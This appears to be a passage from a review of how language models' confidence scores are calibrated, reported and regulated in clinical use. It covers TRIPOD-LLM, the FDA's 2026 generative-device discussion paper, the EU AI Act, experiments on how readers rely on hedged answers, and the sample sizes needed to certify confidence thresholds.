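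A model's self-report cannot replace the check for contamination either. When Fezzi asked the four models whether they recognised each trial, they answered yes for 89% to 99% of the trials. Some of these answers may have been right even when the model could not give the registration number. But answers that are almost always yes give no useful information about which trials a model has memorised.

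The same study illustrates why stated probabilities need to be checked against outcomes from similar cases. DeepSeek forecast exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from giving every trial the same probability. After Fezzi fitted a correction to known outcomes, the score improved to 0.148. This correction required outcome data, which a hospital would hope to avoid collecting.

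Most of the other requirements still apply when a tool reports confidence scores. If the text leaves out an allergy, there is no sentence to mark as doubtful. A score that worked in Groningen may fail at a hospital with different notes, and the same percentage may mean something different in a new version of the model. Each site therefore has to validate the scores against its own reference standard, with enough patients and a known version of the tool.

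Monitoring is the best case for using confidence scores. A sudden change in a tool's average confidence could alert a hospital to a software update or a change in the hospital's records before anyone has reviewed the letters. But errors could increase while the average stays the same, so the hospital would still need to review letters regularly. Once a hospital has tested the scores on its own letters, it can use them to decide which sentences its doctors should check first.

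## What do reporting guidelines and regulators ask for?

Researchers and companies can choose which tests to run unless a journal or regulator requires more. Many medical journals ask authors to follow reporting guidelines, which list what a paper should disclose. Regulators decide what evidence a company needs before it can sell a medical device. None of the guidelines or rules described here limits how far a model's stated confidence may differ from its accuracy.

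### From TRIPOD+AI to TRIPOD-LLM

TRIPOD is a family of checklists for papers about clinical prediction models. These papers often leave out details that readers need to judge or use the models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced the original 2015 checklist with 27 items that cover both conventional statistics and machine learning. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extended it to language models, with 19 main items divided into 50 subitems. The table compares the two on the points that matter most here, with item numbers in brackets.

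| Subject | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measures | The measures used, such as discrimination, calibration and clinical utility (12e) | For most generated text, measures such as consistency, relevance, accuracy and types of error (7a) |
| Probabilities and thresholds | The model's output and how thresholds were chosen (15) | The same, plus how probabilities were determined, for classification and outcome forecasting only (6d, 6e) |
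| Results | Estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups (23a) | Results on prespecified measures or from human evaluation (17) |
| Sample size | A justification of the study's size (10) | Numbers of patients and events, without a justification (16b, 16d) |
| The model | Enough detail for others to use and test it (22) | Name, version and last training date (6a), and the date of use for closed models (7c) |
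| Prompts and settings | No item | How the prompts were developed, and settings such as temperature (6c, 9a, 9b) |
| People who judge outcomes | Qualifications and demographics (8b) | The same, plus their instructions and how well they agreed (7d) |
| Dates of the data | When patients were recruited and followed (5b) | The oldest and newest text used in development and testing (5c) |

The TRIPOD-LLM checklist, published in January 2025, does not name calibration. Item 12e of TRIPOD+AI names it, but only as an example of the measures authors should specify if they used them. Authors who never measured calibration could still complete the item, though a reviewer who reads it will at least think to ask about calibration. Gallifant and colleagues call TRIPOD-LLM a living document, so a later version could add calibration. For now, authors who use a language model to predict a patient's risk can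 follow both checklists.

Item 6e of TRIPOD-LLM also does not cover every case of stated confidence. The guideline treats multiple-choice questions as classification, so researchers running a study like the one by Boie and colleagues have to explain where their percentages came from. The item does not apply when a model writes a long answer and ends it with "90% sure".

Most of the additions deal with problems specific to language models. Readers can use the version and date of use to identify which model gave the answers, even if the provider has since replaced it under the same name. The dates of the text help them judge whether the test cases could have been in the model's training data.

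The checklist is modular because one language model can do many jobs. Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the study's design and the model's task. For example, a study of discharge summaries must describe how the researchers prepared the records (item 10). If the study evaluates the tool in a working hospital, it must also say whether it was registered. The item on errors in generated text lists long answers, documents and summaries, but not chatbots.

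### Full reporting does not make a model good

A reporting guideline does not set a performance standard, so authors could report an expected calibration error of 0.40 and satisfy every item. TRIPOD-LLM also lets authors who use an existing model state that its developer has not released some of the requested information. The Groningen study of discharge summaries could therefore comply by saying that Epic kept its prompt secret, even though readers could not repeat the test without it.

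Judging whether a study's methods were sound requires a different tool, such as PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published for prediction models in 2025. For a study that develops a model, reviewers answer 16 questions about the quality of the methods. For a study that tests one, they answer 18 questions about the risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in the study distort its results. Both sets cover the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers also judge whether the study applies to the patients and setting they have in mind.

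Bentegeac and colleagues' comparison of token probability and stated confidence illustrates the difference between the tools. They chose their cut-offs on the same questions they used to test them. Researchers who disclose this have reported their method properly, but a reviewer should still treat the resulting figures as optimistic.

PROBAST+AI suits a language model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, because that task has predictors and an outcome. It is less suited to a model that writes discharge letters, which have no single outcome. A reviewer could still use its questions about how researchers chose the patients, but would need other questions about what the letters omit and who assessed them.

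### The FDA's discussion paper

In the United States, companies need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many kinds of medical software. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper's web page states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The page also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

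The FDA has usually expected companies to test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's view that this approach may not suit generative devices, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test.

The amount of evidence would depend on the device's risk, which the paper describes on two scales. The first is the device's role, from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting autonomously. The second is how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the device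 only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive.

The same answer could also carry more risk when it goes to a patient. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patients may lack the knowledge to recognise an incorrect output.

The FDA is considering a way to evaluate devices before sale that is loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The company would first run benchmarks, which are large standardised tests that involve no patients. These would cover safety, clinical proficiency and generalisability, meaning whether performance holds up across different patients and ways of asking. Devices that carry out tasks on their own would face extra tests. The company would then confirm the results under realistic conditions. Both steps would test the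 finished product, including its prompt, document search and safeguards, rather than the underlying language model alone.

### What the paper says about uncertainty

Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover, and one of them is "calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral". A device that showed false confidence about contested or outdated information would fail on safety. A related element tests whether a device reassures patients too readily or is slow to send them for urgent care. Another involves repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the information.

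Calibration seems to have a broader meaning here than in statistics. A device could express suitable doubt about every contested treatment and still state 95% confidence on routine questions that it answers correctly only 80% of the time. The benchmark would detect this only if it also compared stated confidence with accuracy on routine questions. Innolitics's description of the element doesn't include a measure, such as the Brier score, or an acceptable level of error.

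A device that defers questions to a doctor needs limits on deferring both too rarely and too often. Suppose a device would get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and it defers 150 questions, including 60 of those 100. It gets 40 of the remaining 850 wrong, so its error rate falls from 10% to 4.7%, but it has also deferred 90 questions that it would have answered correctly. Deferring everything would eliminate errors but make the device useless. The FDA's list counts both refusing too often and sending too many people for urgent care as failures. A company would still have to decide how many unnecessary deferrals to accept for each error avoided, much as it would when setting a classifier's decision threshold.

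### Tests in practice, before and after sale

Innolitics describes five ways to confirm benchmark results, in order of increasing rigour:

| Approach | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes inputs from past patients |
| Shadow deployment | It runs during real care, but its outputs are hidden from those providing the care |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult it |
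| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its outputs on real cases |
| Prospective study | Researchers study its use with new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial |

Not every device would need a prospective study. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that companies would have to specify the scoring rules, expert judges and pass criteria in advance.

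When a question has no single correct answer, evaluators could compare a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the performance of an ordinary clinician. The choice can decide whether the device passes. On the trick questions written by Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, five physicians averaged 66%. A device that scored 70% would beat the physicians' average but disagree with the official answer on three questions in ten. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the FDA is also asking whether to compare some devices with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all.

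After a device goes on sale, the company could rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and monitor for declining performance. The FDA is considering whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale.

The agency also suggests a voluntary file in which the developer of a language model could give the agency confidential information, such as details of training data and planned updates. A company that builds a device on the model could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove that its device is safe and effective.

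### Should a device qualify like a doctor?

The main argument for the competency approach is that nobody tests a doctor on every possible patient. Examiners test a sample of skills, supervisors watch the doctor work, and the licence depends on both. A device that accepts free text can also be given an unlimited range of cases, so reviewers can only test a sample of its abilities and need to choose that sample well. Shared benchmarks would also let reviewers compare devices, which is difficult when each company designs its own test.

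The evidence also supports testing the finished product. Asgari and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone can greatly change the number of major errors, so testing a language model by itself provides little information about a product built on it. Rerunning the benchmarks after an update would address the risk that the update has changed the product's performance, which a single study before sale cannot do.

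A test result is a weaker predictor for a language model than for a doctor, who has also spent years treating patients under supervision. A model's good result on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was much better calibrated on medical entrance questions than on ultrasound cases. A calibration benchmark would therefore have to use cases like those the device will handle in practice, which makes a common examination less useful. A device's mistakes can also spread further than one doctor's, because every hospital that uses the same version may get the same wrong answer.

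Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be essentially new names for the existing steps of verification and validation. The more serious criticism is that the paper Lenz discusses does not explain how a company should derive its pass criteria when outputs vary and the device may keep changing. Lenz argues that this question should come before any discussion of test methods. The FDA itself asks how to choose sample sizes. Until these questions are answered, two companies could both claim competence after passing tests of very different difficulty.

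According to Innolitics, the FDA would let a language model mark answers as an expert judge if it met the same standards of independence as a person. But an independent judge can still be inaccurate. Two of the judge models that Buckley and colleagues tested differed by 17 points in their average scores for the same answers, so the choice of judge could decide whether a device passes.

Public benchmarks can also end up in training data or become too easy. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret, which would reduce the first problem. Wu and colleagues kept most of their cases secret.

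The most disputed idea is relying more on monitoring after sale. Innolitics, which helps companies get medical software authorised, strongly supports it, arguing that a study before sale tests only one version of a device in one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

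Monitoring protects patients only if it finds errors quickly, and an allergy left out of a letter may go unnoticed until the omission harms someone. The case for accepting more uncertainty before sale is therefore strongest for devices whose mistakes are easy to detect and unlikely to cause serious harm.

### Responses to the paper

The FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comments offered competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two risk scales but recommends refining them. It warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

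*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that organisations of doctors and hospitals want technology companies to answer for a device's safety and performance because its makers are best equipped to evaluate it. That is reasonable for facts only the developer knows, such as the model version and prompt. Devices would still need local testing, because the developer does not have each hospital's patients and notes.

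Formal rules could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. Covington also notes that the FDA's new paper does not explain which generative tools count as medical devices, or how its risk scales relate to the three existing device classes. A tool that does not count as a device might never have to pass the benchmarks.

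### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

The FDA has authorised at least one device that contains a language model, but the model's role is narrow. Innolitics reports that the agency cleared a product from UpDoc on December 23, 2025, through the 510(k) process, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The language model conducts the conversation under a clinician's supervision, and a fixed protocol runs within that conversation. Developers can test the protocol like conventional software, which avoids much of the difficulty of validating free text. They still have to check that the model interprets patients' words correctly and relays the protocol's instructions accurately.

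Companies may also decide that a generative feature needs no authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added generative wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature did not need to be submitted to the FDA before sale.

Another Innolitics article describes Limbic's Unpacked as apparently the first generative device to do substantial clinical work on the US market. One software layer checks each patient message and builds a restricted prompt for the language model. Another checks the model's draft reply before the patient hears it, and a supervising clinician receives safety alerts. Being on the market does not establish that the FDA reviewed the device, so Unpacked is weaker evidence of authorisation than UpDoc's clearance.

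### The European Union

The EU Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires medical software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform as its intended use demands. Manufacturers of diagnostic devices must also state the limits of the devices' accuracy. Repeatability is hard to achieve with a language model that can give different answers to the same question.

The AI Act, passed in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk systems. AI in a medical device generally counts as high risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the manufacturer must state that level and the metrics used in the instructions. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override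 it.

The Act as passed applies these requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028, at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. Neither date has arrived, so the 2021 regulation remains the main source of accuracy requirements for these devices.

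Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on them, with an exception for some open models. This requirement goes further than the FDA's file, which is voluntary. The documentation could help a device maker learn a model's known limits, but the maker would still have to test its own product.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 mentions calibration. A manufacturer could declare that its device answers 90% of questions correctly without disclosing how often its answers are correct when it reports 95% confidence. The duty to make output interpretable could support a demand for that figure, but the text does not explicitly require it.

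## Does showing confidence help the people who rely on the answer?

A hospital can show a confidence score to a doctor or patient, who decides how far to trust the answer, or it can have software accept answers that score above a set limit and send the rest to a person. Showing the score helps only if readers interpret it correctly and can do something about a doubtful answer. Whether the software helps depends on how many of the answers it accepts are wrong.

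### What readers believe

Chatbots don't normally display a confidence score, so readers have to judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers. In the first experiment, participants read the model's ordinary explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they took from token probabilities for multiple-choice questions and from P(True) for trivia.

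| Source of the confidence | GPT-3.5: ECE | GPT-3.5: AUROC | PaLM 2: ECE | PaLM 2: AUROC | GPT-4o: ECE | GPT-4o: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.104 | 0.751 | 0.154 | 0.746 | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanation | 0.264 | 0.589 | 0.291 | 0.602 | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.694 | 0.225 | 0.652 | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly trusted the models too much. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers that gave only the model's confidence, but they were no better at spotting the wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 and 0.57). *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly reports that explaining an AI's prediction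 raised participants' confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy.

The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" regardless of their actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched that confidence. The row therefore simulates a system that words its answers to match its confidence, but nobody used such a system in the experiment. The result is also somewhat optimistic, because they chose the cut-offs between the three phrases using the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations.

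Matched wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell which answers to doubt but didn't know enough to correct them. A doctor who can examine the patient or look up a drug may benefit more.

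### Hedges that make people check

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet to check answers. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of them wrong. For two groups, the researchers added a hedge to the start of half the answers, chosen at random. The percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last two columns do not average exactly to the overall accuracy.

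| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedge improved accuracy by about nine points without a measurable increase in time. The impersonal hedge had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Because the hedges were random, they contained no information about which answers were wrong, so the gain must have come from readers' greater caution. Caution helps when half the answers are wrong, but an impersonal hedge on a right answer lowered readers' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%.

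People did best without the AI, but that result depends on the AI's high error rate. The figures in the table imply that if the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 83% with unhedged answers and 77% with no AI.

Small differences in wording can change how often people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's". They also relied on 68% of answers introduced with "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular level of confidence.

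Scores from the model itself have been less helpful than random hedges. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the others saw scores for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. Accuracy was 65.7% without scores and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them, differences that could be due to chance. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores were too overconfident to help. An overconfident model may express little doubt about any of its wrong answers, while random hedges cast doubt on half of them.

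Telling readers what to check may be more useful than giving them a confidence score. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) compared ordinary confidence cues with a system that picks out doubtful passages, explains the doubt and suggests what to do. The study was small, but its 18 participants checked text more efficiently with that system and found the work less demanding.

### Clinicians

Few experiments have shown clinicians a language model's uncertainty. Most trials test the effect of access to a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, for example, students with access to a model included the right diagnosis among their top five suggestions 91.2% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the others. They also spent longer on each case (505 seconds compared with 287) and became more confident. The trial does not show whether seeing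 the model's confidence would have changed these results.

Bedi and colleagues ran the most direct test, using a system that flags doubtful sentences in medical summaries and possible omissions from them. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, completed 75 reviews, which took no longer with the flags than without them. The clinicians detected 50.4% of omissions without the flags and 60.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The share rises to 79.0% if it includes omissions that the system flagged but the clinicians did not detect themselves, but those flags would help patients only if clinicians acted on them.

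A list of alternative diagnoses also expresses uncertainty, without a number. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians who saw such a list for radiology cases were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, with a 95% interval from −4.0 to 9.0. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether the list helped.

Clinicians can also miss a colleague's written doubts when a language model rewrites the document. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that when three language models summarised or revised clinical documents, they turned about two in five of the uncertain statements they kept into definite ones. A clinician who reads "pneumonia" instead of "possible pneumonia" has less reason to check the diagnosis.

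### Errors that look safe

A mostly reliable confidence score may lead people to stop checking high-confidence answers, including the wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 20 of them with high confidence, and doctors without a score catch half of each kind. With a score, they check doubtful answers carefully and catch 90% of those errors, but catch only 10% of the high-confidence ones. The total they miss falls from 50 to 26, but the high-confidence errors they miss rise from 10 to 18. If half of all the errors were high-confidence, the score would not reduce the total missed. Even when the total falls, the score could do net harm if the high-confidence errors were more dangerous.

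The best evidence for this concern involves citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. After judging whether the sources supported that answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

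The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians thought a source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But when the AI was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases with apparent support, compared with 23 of 25 without. The comparison was not randomised, and wrong answers that seem well supported may be harder to recognise. Citations may also persuade people more than a confidence percentage does.

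Villavicencio and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment, though with laypeople. When shown uncertainty for each reasoning step, people clicked a link for 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7% without it, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. A single score for the whole answer had no clear effect on either.

Kim and colleagues' results are weak evidence against this objection. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, and those who had seen impersonal hedges were right 32.8% of the time. People who never saw a hedge were right 33.0% of the time, so there is no sign that the missing hedge made anyone less careful. The evidence is weak because the hedges were placed at random and people answered only eight questions, which gave them little reason to start trusting unhedged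 answers.

Measuring over-reliance also requires accurate reference labels. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a study of a scan classifier, found that the measured rate of over-reliance fell from 15.6% to 7.8% when the researchers used an independent standard and kept only the unambiguous images. In all the remaining cases, the classifier had missed disease and people had accepted its answer. To test the objection directly, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to see or not see a calibrated score over many cases, then count the confident errors that each group missed.

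### Choosing which answers nobody checks

With automatic deferral, nobody routinely checks the accepted answers. If *c* is the confidence in an answer and *t* the threshold for accepting it, the two quantities that matter are

$$\text{coverage} = P(c \ge t), \qquad \text{error rate} = P(\text{wrong} \mid c \ge t)$$

Suppose a hospital has marked 1,000 of a model's answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong |
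|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 400 | 12 |
| 80% to 94% | 350 | 38 |
| Below 80% | 250 | 100 |

A confidence threshold of 95% accepts 400 answers with an error rate of 3% and sends the other 600 to a person for review. A threshold of 80% accepts 750 with an error rate of 6.7% and sends 250. Lowering the threshold saves 350 reviews but lets through 38 more errors, about one for every nine reviews saved.

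The better threshold also depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they catch 90% of the errors they see, about 26 errors remain with the higher threshold and 60 with the lower one. But if they have to rush through 600 answers and catch only half of the errors, 81 remain with the higher threshold, so the lower one is safer.

A system can also withhold doubtful advice from a clinician who is handling the case anyway. *Just how sure are you?* illustrates this with a system that shows a model's suggestion only when the model's confidence is at least 6 on a scale from 1 to 10.

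A hospital cannot tell from AUROC or ECE how many answers it can accept. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) shows this for nine confidence measures, using five open models and three sets of questions about medical images. It reports certified coverage, the share of answers that software can accept with 95% confidence, based on labelled cases, that the error rate stays below a limit. On one set, a probe and a measure based on token probabilities had almost the same AUROC (0.627 and 0.625), but with a 20% error limit their certified coverage was 2.1% and 7.1%. On another set, the measure with the lowest ECE had lower certified coverage than two measures whose scores were not probabilities.

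Coverage at a low error rate depends on the most confident answers, while AUROC and ECE average over all of them. Ranking two doubtful answers correctly raises AUROC but doesn't change the workload if a person reviews both.

### How many labelled cases a guarantee needs

The 3/*n* rule for letters in which reviewers find no errors also applies to accepted answers. To rule out an error rate of α with 95% confidence, the exact condition is

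$$(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.05$$

The formula gives a minimum of 14 cases for a limit of 20%, 29 for 10% and 59 for 5%. Bedi and colleagues use it to set a minimum of 19 documents for a limit of 15%.

A hospital needs more cases if reviewers find any errors. For a limit of 5%, a single error raises the number of cases needed from 59 to 93, and ten errors raise it to about 340. Only accepted answers count, so if 40% of answers pass the threshold, the hospital has to mark about 850 answers to obtain 340 accepted ones. In the example above, the 400 answers with 12 errors are just enough to support a 5% limit for the higher threshold, if the hospital chose this threshold before looking at the results. If it tried many thresholds and kept the best one, it would need a larger margin.

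Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested thresholds without that margin. They chose the threshold that accepted the most answers while keeping the error rate on the labelled questions at or below 20%. On new questions, its error rate exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. Certified thresholds exceeded 20% in 1 of 210 cases. A fixed cut-off of 0.8, which requires no labels, exceeded it in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers.

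A hospital can also use some of its labels to improve the confidence score. With 1,000 labelled questions from one set, using half to retrain a probe and half to certify the threshold raised certified coverage across the five models from 6.8% to 37.6%. But with only 500 labels, one of the stronger models had a certified coverage of 48.7% when all of them were used to certify the threshold and 5.1% when half were used for retraining.

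Under stricter limits, the software could answer few questions without review. At 10%, the best single model could answer 26.9% of one set of questions without review, and at 5%, none of the 462 combinations tested allowed any unreviewed answers. These models answered only 31% to 72% of the questions correctly, so more accurate models may do better. A judge model produced the labels, and the guarantee covers only questions like those in the labelled set.
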